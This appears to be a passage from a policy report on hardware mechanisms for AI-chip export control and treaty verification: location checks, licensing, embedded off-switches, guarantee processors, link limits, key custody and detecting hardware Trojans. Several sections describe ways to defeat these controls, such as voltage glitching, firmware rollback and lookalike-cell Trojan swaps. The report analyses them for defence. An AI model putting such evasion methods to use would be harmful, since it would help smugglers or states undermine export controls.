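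Nvidia has gone furthest in practice. Its Fleet Intelligence software uses server data and communication delays to estimate whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool, until then optional, for "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The software is free, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

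That makes it hard to argue that location checks are impractical for large numbers of chips. It is less clear whether Fleet Intelligence catches smugglers. It covers few chips compared with the more than 450,000 advanced AI chips that smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate quoted by Tavenner. The new requirement also applies to a class of known customers, whereas smuggled chips often pass through shell companies that disappear after the sale. If a chip never runs the software, no one is alerted unless they were expecting it to report.

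Nvidia also has a conflict of interest if its own servers do the measuring, because it could lose a customer if they raise an alarm. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers instead. CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. BIS would let companies test their own methods before it chooses one.

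### Scale, borders and rented computing power

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because it would need vast infrastructure, reliable international cooperation and intensive verification. But a handful of servers could easily handle the measurements themselves. If five landmarks each checked a million chips twenty times a day, they would exchange about 1,160 short messages per second in total.

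The criticism is stronger when applied to the work people would have to do. Data-centre firewalls normally block outside pings, so every owner would have to let the landmarks' pings through. If 1% of a million chips that were where their owners said failed the check on a given day, investigators would also have 10,000 false alarms to explain. The unsigned brief proposes flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over several hours or days, which would prevent many false alarms caused by temporary faults but not those caused by a permanently slow connection. BIS has a small budget for investigating the rest.

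Better software cannot fully solve the problem of locating chips near borders. Gdańsk is about 100 km from Kaliningrad, so a signal makes the round trip in only 1 ms, less than the usual delay at the edge of the network. The brief cites research that located devices to within about 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe, and with similar precision using 450 in the United States. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shenzhen, but not to reliably tell Gdańsk from Kaliningrad. Regulators could put landmarks inside data centres near a border or inspect those sites in person. Most chips would need neither, since most permitted data centres are much further from a restricted country.

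Tech Policy Press also points out that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location check cannot show who is using the chip. Supporters concede this, and the brief excludes cloud access from its scope. Other rules have to cover it, such as the November 2026 rule on remote access or audits of how much computing power a cloud company sells to each customer. If location checks made smuggling harder, more Chinese developers might rent chips abroad, and those rules would matter more.

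CSET expects location checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but it also finds "significant shortcomings" that it thinks policymakers have not taken seriously enough. An imperfect check can still help enforce export controls, because catching some smugglers makes smuggling riskier for the others. A treaty between rival governments would need a higher standard. Brass and Aarne expected moderately secure checks to deter companies that fear being caught, but thought a state that did not mind discovery could keep trying until it found a way to fool them.

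### What has to be in the chip from the start

Much of the system can be added to chips already sold. A firmware update could let the chip answer landmarks, the server could run a program that relays the messages, and the landmarks are ordinary computers. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a former Intel firmware engineer, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) that Nvidia's public documents describe the secret key as stored on the die and that the update would not be much work.

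Estimates of the time required vary. Transformer cites an IAPS estimate of as little as six months, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based tracking as highly feasible but gives a timeline of two to four years. Different security requirements could explain part of the gap, since a check for cooperative customers can be deployed sooner than one for verifying a treaty.

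An update cannot give an old chip more secure storage for its key. Rollback protection, which stops an owner from reinstalling firmware without the location check, also depends on the hardware. The same report says the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough and concludes that new chips could be needed. Rolling back the firmware would stop the chip from responding to location checks rather than make it give false responses, so the weakness matters less if a missing response reliably leads to an investigation.

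*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a secure guarantee processor alongside each AI chip. It finds that location checks do not need the processor's full capabilities, only a device that can prove its identity, although stronger physical protection for the key used in that proof would make the result much more trustworthy. The processor could also improve privacy by measuring its own distance from a landmark and revealing only that it was in a permitted area.

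A manufacturing condition for location checks could therefore be quite narrow. Before a chip left the factory, someone would verify that it held a unique key in protected storage, had its public key in the registry, resisted firmware rollback and answered a test challenge promptly. The regulator could add landmarks or change the time limits later. A chip that had to shut itself down after failing a check would need more at manufacture, including a clock that its owner could not stop or reset.

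## Designs for metering, licensing and switching off chips

Engineers have proposed four designs that would limit how people use a chip, whereas a regulator who times its replies only learns roughly where it is. Offline licensing makes a chip stop unless it regularly receives a signed authorisation. Embedded off-switches build thousands of copies of the same check into the silicon. A guarantee processor monitors a chip's data traffic and can enforce rules on it. A link limit restricts how many chips can work together at high speed.

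Under all the licensing schemes, a chip stops on its own when no new authorisation arrives, much as a train stops when the driver lets go of a dead man's handle. None of the schemes relies on sending the chip a command to stop, because the owner of a smuggled chip could disconnect it and shield it from radio signals.

### Licensing through firmware

The quickest of these designs to deploy is a version of offline licensing that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update, with no new hardware. Petrie (2024) described it in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*. Each licence is a small file containing the ID of one chip, a serial number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run. A regulator signs the file with its private key, and the chip checks the signature using a public key in its firmware.

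When the chip starts, it checks its memory for a licence with its own ID, a valid signature and a serial number higher than any it has used before. It permanently records the new number, adds the licence's allowance to its meter and begins work. The meter counts down with every cycle. The chip stops when the meter reaches zero, until it finds another licence. The chip never has to be online, since the owner can request licences by email and carry them to an isolated machine.

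Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week. He chose cycles because every chip can already count them and he only wanted to switch chips on or off. For a rule about the size of training runs, a cycle count gives an upper bound on the operations a chip has performed. An H100 can perform at most about 5.8 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations in that week, so a run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would need at least 17,000 such licences.

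An owner who could erase the chip's record of used licences could reuse one licence forever. Ordinary flash memory is easy to rewrite, so Petrie suggests keeping the record in microscopic fuses, which the chip can burn but nobody can restore. A chip may have only tens or hundreds of fuses to spare, though. If each licence burns one, 100 fuses would last less than two years with weekly licences and about eight years with monthly ones. The chip could instead generate a random request each time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. It would then need no record, but it couldn't restart without a reply.

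Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version would take six, and that both new and already sold chips could have the licence check within a year. These estimates are rough because chip makers keep the relevant details secret. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 does describe signed firmware and rollback protection, which the design needs. Doubts about the security of that rollback protection matter more here than for location checks, because an owner who reinstalls old firmware removes the licence check and keeps a fully working processor.

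The design is meant to stop owners from bypassing it cheaply on thousands of chips. It is weaker against someone with laboratory equipment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a common attack in which the owner loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage just as it checks the signature, so that the check passes by mistake. This may be hard to repeat reliably on a large fleet. A bug in a signed firmware release could be more damaging, because exploiting it might need only software and would work on every chip that still accepts that release.

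### Off-switches throughout the silicon

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design meant to make physical attacks impractical by repeating the licence check in thousands of places on each chip. Each check is done by a small circuit called a security block, which controls an essential part of the chip, such as an adder or a switch that routes data. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

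When the chip powers on, each block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does nothing. The block generates a nonce, a random number for one-time use, from electrical noise in a ring of logic gates. The owner sends the nonces to whoever authorises the chip, who signs each one and returns the signatures as licences. Each block checks its licence with the authoriser's public key and, if the signature is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance. It subtracts one for every operation, and its part of the chip stops again when the allowance reaches zero.

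An old licence cannot be reused because it contains the wrong nonce. A million chips with 10,000 blocks each, licensed twice a day for five years, would use about 3.7 × 10¹³ nonces. A 128-bit nonce has 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any already used is about 10⁻²⁵. The block also contains no secret to steal, since it holds only a public key, which is part of the circuit pattern.

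Most of the circuitry checks the signature. A compact circuit for ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

Ansari considers this budget tight once designers add protection against voltage glitches and against attackers who infer secrets from a circuit's power use. Power-use attacks are less of a concern for Petrie's main design, which has no secret key on the chip. Even if each block needed five times as many transistors, the blocks would make up only 2.5% of the chip. The extra layout work is harder to estimate. Petrie accepts that adding thousands of blocks could complicate the layout, and that a faulty block could disable a chip its owner is entitled to use.

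Petrie mainly considers a secret project with $1 billion and good hardware engineers that tries to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A more ambitious goal is to resist a state that attacks openly. Laboratories can rewire circuits with a focused ion beam, but most machines in common use are too coarse for the most advanced chips, and the attacker would have to make thousands of edits to each chip. The attacker might more easily find a route through the chip that no block controls, so auditors would have to check the layout for gaps. They would also have to examine finished chips in case someone had altered the design.

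Petrie would mix in other kinds of block in case the signature scheme is broken. One kind uses no cryptography. It shares 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser, and each licence has to reveal 50 that the block picks at random. After 100 licences, an attacker knows at most half the secret and has to guess about 25 of the next 50 bits. Trying all 2²⁵ combinations at one attempt per second would take about a year.

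### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

A licence check alone allows or stops everything a chip does. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes finer control by putting a guarantee processor in the same enclosure as the AI chip, with the enclosure designed to react to tampering. In the strongest version, all data passes through an "interlock" that the processor controls. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) had already outlined this arrangement.

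A developer could use the processor to prove that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing its exact size, or that the run did not use a particular dataset. An outside evaluator could test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the test. The processor could also enforce rules by halting a run that exceeded a cap, or by releasing a model's weights only to chips with the same protection. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that software-only proofs could in theory verify some of these claims, but are still far too computationally intensive for AI.

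Counting the operations used to train or run a large model is difficult because the work moves back and forth between thousands of chips. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne propose that each guarantee processor keep a separate entry for every contributing chip and send the full list with its data. The recipient changes an entry only if the incoming figure is higher, so A ends up with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B. For a million chips, the list would be about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes the chips routinely exchange.

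A developer could still cheat by passing off a half-trained model as outside data. To prevent this, the processor could refuse large inputs unless an auditor had approved them or had first seen them several months earlier. With a three-month delay and a cap of 10²⁶ operations per run, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10²⁷ operations, and the nine waits between them would add 27 months.

The enclosure may be harder to build than the processor. A mesh of fine conductors in the enclosure's walls can detect drilling and trigger the erasure of all keys. Capacitors could also disable the chip by releasing a surge that burns out critical circuits. The enclosure has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so heat, air or coolant must pass through its walls. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the top rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for cryptographic hardware. They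 think a state could probably defeat even today's best enclosures, although the cost per device is unknown.

How much tamper protection a chip needs depends on whether the developer is making a claim about past work or a promise about future work. For past work, visible traces of tampering are enough, because an inspector who finds them can disregard that machine's evidence. A promise about future work needs an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it. Otherwise, a state that no longer minded being caught could remove the guarantee processor and continue training.

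Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% to satisfy regulations. These figures give engineers a target but don't predict what the system would cost. Some rules would also be impossible to automate. For example, a processor can't detect whether a user searching for software flaws wants to repair or exploit them. A developer could also get around the cap by combining several specialised models, each trained below it, though *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* expects the combined system to be less capable because its parts are smaller.

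### Limits on links between chips

Frontier training normally needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so limiting their connections could cap the size of a training run without anyone examining the work. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a "fixed set", which researchers at the think tank RAND proposed in 2024, the manufacturer groups chips into a pod, where they communicate at full speed with each other but very slowly with anything outside. With an adjustable cap, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of other chips before exchanging data with them, and a regulator can change how many it may connect to.

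The adjustable cap would probably rely on encryption, with each chip receiving decryption keys only for approved partners. Petrie and Aarne estimated that encrypting all traffic on the H100's fast links, which carry 900 billion bytes a second, would take about 3% of the chip's computing capacity, at about 75 operations per byte. Dedicated circuits, which the H100 already has for its slower connections, could reduce this.

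Ansari discusses a proposal to limit traffic outside the pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Suppose two pods are training a model together and each update is 200 gigabytes. A link running at 900 gigabytes a second could carry an update in about a fifth of a second, but the restricted link would take more than 200 seconds. Ordinary training exchanges updates every few seconds, so the pods would spend nearly all their time waiting.

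Low-communication training avoids most of that delay because each pod works alone for long periods before combining its results with the others. The developers of a model called INTELLECT-1 combined results only once every 38 minutes. At that interval, a 200-second transfer would take up less than a tenth of the time. Older studies cited by Ansari report that startups had trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, and that large-scale training could work with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Those studies did not settle whether such methods could keep up with frontier training. A regulator could set a stricter limit in response, but that would also slow legitimate scientific computing, and Ansari found no quantitative analysis of where to set it.

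Link limits also depend on the owner being unable to tamper with even a few chips. An attacker has to unlock every chip to get around licensing, but could get around a link limit by compromising just a few that then pass averaged updates between otherwise intact pods. Repairs are also a problem, because large clusters regularly need replacement chips and there is no established way to add them securely to a fixed set.

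### What has to be settled before manufacture

| Design | Fixed in the hardware | Can be added or changed later | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Permanent ID, rollback protection and secure memory | Licence check and regulator's public key | Owners without the means to attack thousands of chips physically |
| Embedded off-switches | All the security blocks, including the public key | Who receives licences, and how often | A secret $1 billion project, and ideally a state |
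| Guarantee processor | Processor and data path, if built into the chip | Separate processor, enclosure and rules | States, though early versions may fall short |
| Link limits | Identity checks and encryption for fast links | The size of an adjustable cap | Owners who cannot compromise even a few chips |

A manufacturer could add a guarantee processor to an existing system by replacing the network interface controller, which connects an AI chip to the wider cluster. This would be quicker than redesigning the chip and would work with several brands of chip, but an attacker might find a separate part easier to bypass. It would also complicate a manufacturing condition, because someone else installs the part during server assembly and inspectors would have to check it then, not at the foundry.

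For a built-in version, Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to make older ones obsolete for frontier work. That is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day a manufacturer starts. If one had started in April 2025, when they were writing, the older chips would have remained useful for frontier work until at least the end of 2028.

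To support firmware licensing, a condition of manufacture could require only the secure hardware that a later licence check would depend on. A rule requiring embedded off-switches would have to apply before the foundry made its masks.

### How close the designs are to working

Ansari rates the twenty mechanisms on a four-level scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist, and "near-term" means that only engineering remains. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without working prototypes, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear route to a product. Ansari based the ratings on published literature and chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed.

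Cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring and physical inspections are in the highest category of readiness. Chip registries and location checks in software are near-term. On-chip metering, embedded off-switches and the guarantee processor require R&D. Link limits built into the chip are speculative, as is a system that requires several governments to sign before a training run can start.

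The mechanisms Ansari considers most useful for a treaty are mostly in the two lower categories. A domestic regulator can often rely on a cloud company's records and punish it for lying, but rival states need evidence that doesn't depend on the honesty of each other's companies. Collecting that evidence without exposing trade secrets requires hardware that both sides trust.

Nvidia's H100 already has a basic on-chip meter, with counters for its operations, memory accesses and power use. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they are poor evidence against an owner who wants to cheat. Ansari suggests adapting them for domestic rules, where companies mostly cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for international rules.

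There has been some progress on individual parts. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail from outside. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) presents designs for circuits that slow a chip without stopping it. The signal to slow down could come from any trusted source, potentially including a licence check.

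Researchers simulated an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, running language models. Reducing one of its shared memory caches to an eighth of its size cut speed by 80% while a model was reading a prompt. Making the same cache eight times slower to respond had a similar effect while the model was writing its answer. Most of the other kinds of software they tried slowed down much less. The circuits that impose these limits need fewer than about 10,000 flip-flops, the one-bit memory cells in a processor, and take effect in less than a tenth of a millisecond.

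This makes it more plausible that throttling would add little overhead, but the test was a simulation and covered only running trained models. Ma and colleagues also assume that nobody can alter the chip's circuits, a problem that Petrie's thousands of blocks are meant to solve. An 80% cut may not be enough, because an owner could make up for it with five times as many chips. RAND's licensing proposal would cut unlicensed chips to 1% of their normal performance, so an owner would need a hundred times as many.

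### Who holds the licence keys

Whoever signs the licences can switch off other people's computers by refusing to sign. Nvidia's objection to kill switches applies much more directly here than to location checks. A government could withhold licences during a trade dispute, or a regulator could use them against a company it disliked. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving this power to the few that produce them, and considers this a political problem that better engineering cannot remove. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which supporters of AI treaties often cite as a model, inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and cannot switch off a reactor remotely.

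A thief who copied the private key could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the scheme but leave chips working. If the thief also destroyed every original and backup of the key, every chip that depended on it would stop permanently once its licence ran out. An accident that destroyed the keys would have the same result.

Petrie suggests dividing control among several key holders. If any three of five holders must sign, a thief needs three keys to unlock the chips, but any three holders can shut down every chip by refusing to sign. Requiring all five signatures would make theft harder but give each holder a veto. If any single signature were enough, a shutdown would require all five holders to refuse, but one stolen key could unlock every chip. A country that fears losing its data centres would prefer the single signature, while one that fears a rival's secret training run would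 want all five, so no threshold satisfies both.

Another precaution is to use a different key for each batch of chips, so that one theft affects fewer of them. But in Petrie's design the public key is part of the circuit pattern, so the foundry would need at least one new mask for every new key. A chip already sold could never change its key, so a stolen key would unlock its whole batch permanently. With firmware licensing, an update could replace the key, but the company that signs the firmware could then override the regulator.

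The keys would also have to be in constant use, so their holders could not lock them in a vault. With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two renewals a day, the authoriser would have to sign about 230,000 nonces a second, unless one signature could cover many blocks. Petrie recommends keeping the keys in certified security hardware, with encrypted backups in several places. More backups reduce the chance of losing a key but give thieves more targets.

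If licences last for days, a network failure need not stop a data centre immediately. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that an operator could receive licences by physical delivery and that chips could slow down instead of shutting off when a licence expires. But longer licences help smugglers. A 90-day licence on a stolen chip may last long enough to train a large model.

The allowance in Petrie's security blocks returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so long licences don't help after a power cut. If a storm cut both electricity and communications, a data centre could not restart until a courier had taken the new nonces to the authoriser and brought back licences. With the firmware design, an owner can prepare for this by storing spare licences, but smugglers could stockpile them too.

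Designers could also limit what the key holders control. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could always run small jobs and approved programs, even without a licence. A hospital could then keep using an approved model during a licensing dispute. But nobody could reliably force owners to correct these permanent permissions, so a loophole might stay open for the life of the chip. *Resourced Authority* (2026) describes a hardware ceiling that no licence can exceed. This would reduce what a thief could do with a stolen key, but it would not protect an owner whose licence the key holders refused to renew.

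A guarantee processor that could prove claims but not stop the chip would avoid the problem of licence keys. A government that discovered a violation would have to respond through courts, sanctions or diplomacy while the chips kept running.

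## Laboratory evidence on checking a finished chip against its design

A rule requiring any of these features would need someone to show that the design does what the rule requires, that the factory made that design, and that the chip delivered to the data centre is one the factory made. A gap in any of these checks can defeat the rule. For example, if a design flaw lets the owner reset a usage meter, a chip that matches its layout perfectly will still have that flaw.

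### Checking the design before manufacture

Reviewers can read the code for the safety feature before the chip is made. They would check, for example, whether any factory test modes stay open after production. One common mode links the chip's one-bit memory cells into long chains so that a test machine can read and overwrite them. If it stayed open, an owner could use it to rewrite the meter or copy a private key.

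Reviewers can also simulate the design, but they cannot test every possible input. A single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

A formal proof covers every possible input. For a licence check, an engineer might state the property that the work done so far never exceeds the total allowance of the licences accepted. Software proves that this holds at start-up, when both figures are zero, and that if it holds at one clock cycle, it must also hold at the next, whatever the inputs. The property therefore holds for any sequence of commands, however long. Other standard software checks that the gates in the finished layout compute the same functions as the code, so the proof also applies to the file that goes to the foundry.

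The proof covers only the property someone thought to state, and only the chip's logic, so it does not rule out attacks that disturb the chip's voltage.

Some security designs are public. OpenTitan, a project that Google started with several partners, publishes the design of a complete root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, from AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a root of trust that designers can build into larger data-centre processors. Anyone can read the code and rerun the tests, which matters if the people relying on the feature don't trust each other. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that a guarantee processor would have to be fully open source for rival states to accept it. But Caliptra would be a very small part of an AI chip. The chip's designer supplies the fuses and the surrounding connections, and a mistake in those connections can make a sound security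 block ineffective. The rest of the processor normally stays secret.

In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) give an example of how much depends on the surroundings. They had AI tools examine one module of NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator design from Nvidia that is far simpler than an H100. The module receives configuration requests and forwards them to other parts of the accelerator. The tools identified what needed protecting, proposed a threat and wrote the tests. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission. It forwarded 30 to working parts of the accelerator, and the other was deliberately sent to an unused address. The request format has no field for the sender's privileges.

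Hasan and colleagues do not claim that products containing NVDLA are vulnerable, because another part of the chip might filter requests before they reach NVDLA. A reviewer who saw only this module could not tell whether that happens. Someone certifying a usage meter would have the same difficulty if the designer disclosed only the meter's code.

The case study shows that AI tools can find a missing check, but it does not measure how many they overlook. Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* that unreliable AI-based testing tools can themselves lead to security breaches. The risk is smaller if AI proposes properties and tests while a simulator or proof checker decides whether they hold. A wrong suggestion then mostly wastes time, but a property that nobody proposes still goes unchecked.

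### Comparing chips with their layouts

A factory, or someone with access to its files, could alter a sound chip design before production. Engineers call such an unauthorised change a hardware Trojan. To look for one, they usually open the chip, photograph its structures with a scanning electron microscope and compare the images with the original layout.

The best public test of this method is by Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, presented in 2023. They used four chips that Moos had designed, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes. Nobody could add Trojans to chips that already existed. Instead, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* explains, Moos altered the design files and the rest of the team searched for the differences without knowing what or where they were. He made ten changes per chip. Some added a logic cell where the chip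 had only filler, and others replaced one logic cell with another. (A cell is a ready-made building block, such as a single logic gate.)

The team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the bottom layer, where the cells are. They took several thousand microscope images. Software then stitched the images together, lined them up with the layout and compared each cell with others that had the same label.

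| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Microscope time | 34 hours | 23 hours | 53 hours | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The software examined 3.4 million cells and raised 517 false alarms, few enough for a person to check by eye. All three misses and most of the false alarms came from the 28 nm chip, on which a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

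This is strong evidence that the method works on small chips made with older processes. The evidence does not cover the wiring, because the team photographed only the bottom layer. A chip with every cell in place but two of them connected differently would have passed. To check the wiring, a laboratory has to remove and photograph the metal layers one at a time. *SAMSEM* (2026), which presents software for recognising metal lines in such images, notes that the process often produces hundreds of gigabytes of data, that dust and preparation errors can hide important connections, and that software tuned to one layer may fail on another.

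### Cells that look the same

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reexamined the same images to find out whether a better microscope would have prevented the misses. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise and recorded the positions of its vias, the tiny vertical connections to the wiring. They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, scoring the similarity of their via patterns from 0 (no match) to 1 (identical).

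The average score was 0.5 for the 28 nm chip and between 0.35 and 0.37 for the others. Five pairs of 28 nm cells scored 1, so a sharper picture of the vias would not help tell them apart. The 90 nm and 40 nm chips had one such pair each. In nearly all the pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs. For instance, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while the buffer that resembles it outputs a 1.

Dorschel and colleagues showed how an attacker could use this on Ibex, a small open-source processor. They swapped two cells in a 28 nm layout and three in a 65 nm layout, so that the processor would treat every program as fully privileged. They did not manufacture either version. A similar swap in an AI chip might make a licence check accept any signature.

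Such a crude change should be easy to catch by giving the chip an invalid licence. An attacker could avoid this by making the Trojan wait for a secret trigger, but that would require altering many more cells, leaving more changes to find under a microscope.

As a precaution, Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use the nine cell types in the five identical 28 nm pairs. The chip grew by 0.013%, and speed and power changed by less than 0.05%. An attacker could still insert one of the nine types, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. With their improved comparison method, they also found all the changes in the original test, including the three that the first team missed, though with more false alarms at 65 nm. A manufacturing condition could require designers to exclude lookalike cells, as long as the rule applied before they finished the layout.

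Some changes don't alter the shapes. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014), in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*, proposed changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* showed on a purpose-built chip that electron and ion microscopes can reveal such changes. Dorschel and colleagues accept this but expect that imaging a whole die at that quality would be expensive and difficult. An inspector could probably afford such images for the security circuit and little else.

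Designers can also try to leave no room in a chip's layout for an attacker to insert a Trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams hardened layouts for a 7 nm process against three specialists who tried to insert Trojans. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit. Hardening may make an attack more difficult, but someone would still have to inspect the chips.

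### X-rays and infrared light

X-ray imaging can show a chip's wiring in three dimensions without the removal of any layers. The most precise method is ptychography. An X-ray beam illuminates overlapping spots on the chip, a detector records how the structures scatter it, and software works out which structures would produce those patterns. Ptychography needs a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building.

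Levi and Aeppli (2022), in *The Naked Chip*, describe an X-ray imaging method for flat samples. The chip is tilted and rotated in the beam because X-rays at the energies used penetrate only about 30 micrometres, too little to cross a chip from edge to edge. To test the method, they put a small flaw in the design file, and it was obvious when they compared the file with the X-ray image.

The difficulty is that scanning is slow. A 0.3 mm square took 30 hours to scan at a resolution of 500 nm, and an area 40 micrometres wide took 60 hours at 19 nm. At the finer resolution, scanning an 814 mm² H100 die would take about 3,500 years. Levi and Aeppli expected better X-ray sources and optics to increase the usable beam 10,000-fold one day, which would reduce the time to about four months.

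In 2024, researchers at the Swiss Light Source improved the resolution to 4 nm, which is fine enough to show individual transistors. But according to Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, they first cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, so the method was destructive in that case. The scan took 40 hours. Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reported that a synchrotron upgrade could in theory reduce this to one hour.

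Laboratory X-ray machines are far less precise. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that resolves features as small as 160 nm, and gives a resolution of 300 nm to 1 micrometre for most commercial machines. Laboratory machines could reveal an extra die in a package, but not a swapped gate.

Infrared inspection is much cheaper. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph the circuits through the back of a chip, even one already on a circuit board. Huang (2023) used this method in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* to identify memory blocks and other large structures, with each pixel covering one to two micrometres.

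That would be useful for some checks on an AI chip. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimetre, so a 40,000-transistor security block of the kind Petrie proposed would measure about 20 micrometres, or at least ten pixels, on each side. An inspector could see whether something of the right size was there, but a Trojan of 40 transistors would fit inside a single pixel.

Huang therefore suggests pairing the camera with a self-test that depends on the chip's detailed logic. A Trojan would need extra circuitry to fake the right answer, and if the test is demanding enough, that circuitry should be large enough for the camera to detect. Huang estimated what this would take but did not test it against a real Trojan. The camera also needs a clear view of the chip's back. On an AI chip, someone would have to remove the cooling hardware first, and some of the newest manufacturing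 processes put power wiring on the back, which would block the light.

### From a square millimetre to an AI chip

The AI chips on sale in 2026 come mostly from 5 nm and 3 nm-class processes, several generations beyond 28 nm, the most advanced process in the Bochum test. They are also hundreds of times larger than the 28 nm chip tested. At the rate of that test, one microscope would need about three and a half years to photograph a single layer of an H100, and Nvidia's later chips combine two dies of roughly that size. The memory stacks beside the dies also contain logic that inspectors might want to check.

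Faster microscopes remove much of this difficulty. ZEISS sells one with 91 parallel beams that can photograph a square centimetre in about three hours, with pixels 3.5 nm wide. At that speed, an H100 layer would take about a day and produce some 70 terabytes of images. If the finest layers needed 1 nm pixels, each would take about 12 days at the same rate per pixel. A modern processor has more than 15 layers of wiring, although the upper ones are coarser and quicker to photograph.

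Preparing the chip may be the harder part. DiBattista, Chivas and colleagues (2025), in *Full Chip Backside Delayering of 10 nm Node Integrated Circuits*, showed that a laboratory can remove the layers of a whole 10 nm chip from the back. They thinned the silicon to under 5 micrometres, removed the rest with a gas, and then removed the layers underneath with a beam of argon ions. The gas also destroyed the transistors, leaving only the insulation around them, so later images showed only where the transistors had been.

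These results make it plausible that a well-equipped laboratory could photograph most of an AI chip within weeks, but they don't show how many Trojans it would find. No one appears to have published a blind test of a 5 nm or 3 nm chip like the one at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalike cells to become more common as features shrink, which is a reasonable guess based on only one 28 nm library.

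An inspector could save time by photographing only the security circuit and its connections. With the 91-beam microscope, a square millimetre would take about two minutes per layer once the sample was ready. But a Trojan elsewhere on the chip might route work around the security circuit, so the inspector would also have to photograph random areas that the factory could not predict.

### How many chips to destroy

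Imaging at this level destroys the chip, so an inspector can check only a sample. As with random return requests, if a fraction p of the chips are bad, the chance that n randomly chosen chips are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find at least one bad chip with confidence c, the inspector needs this to be no more than 1 − c. The smallest sample that achieves this is

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

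Finding at least one bad chip with 95% confidence requires a random sample of 299 chips if 1% are bad (ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1, rounded up), and 2,995 if 0.1% are bad.

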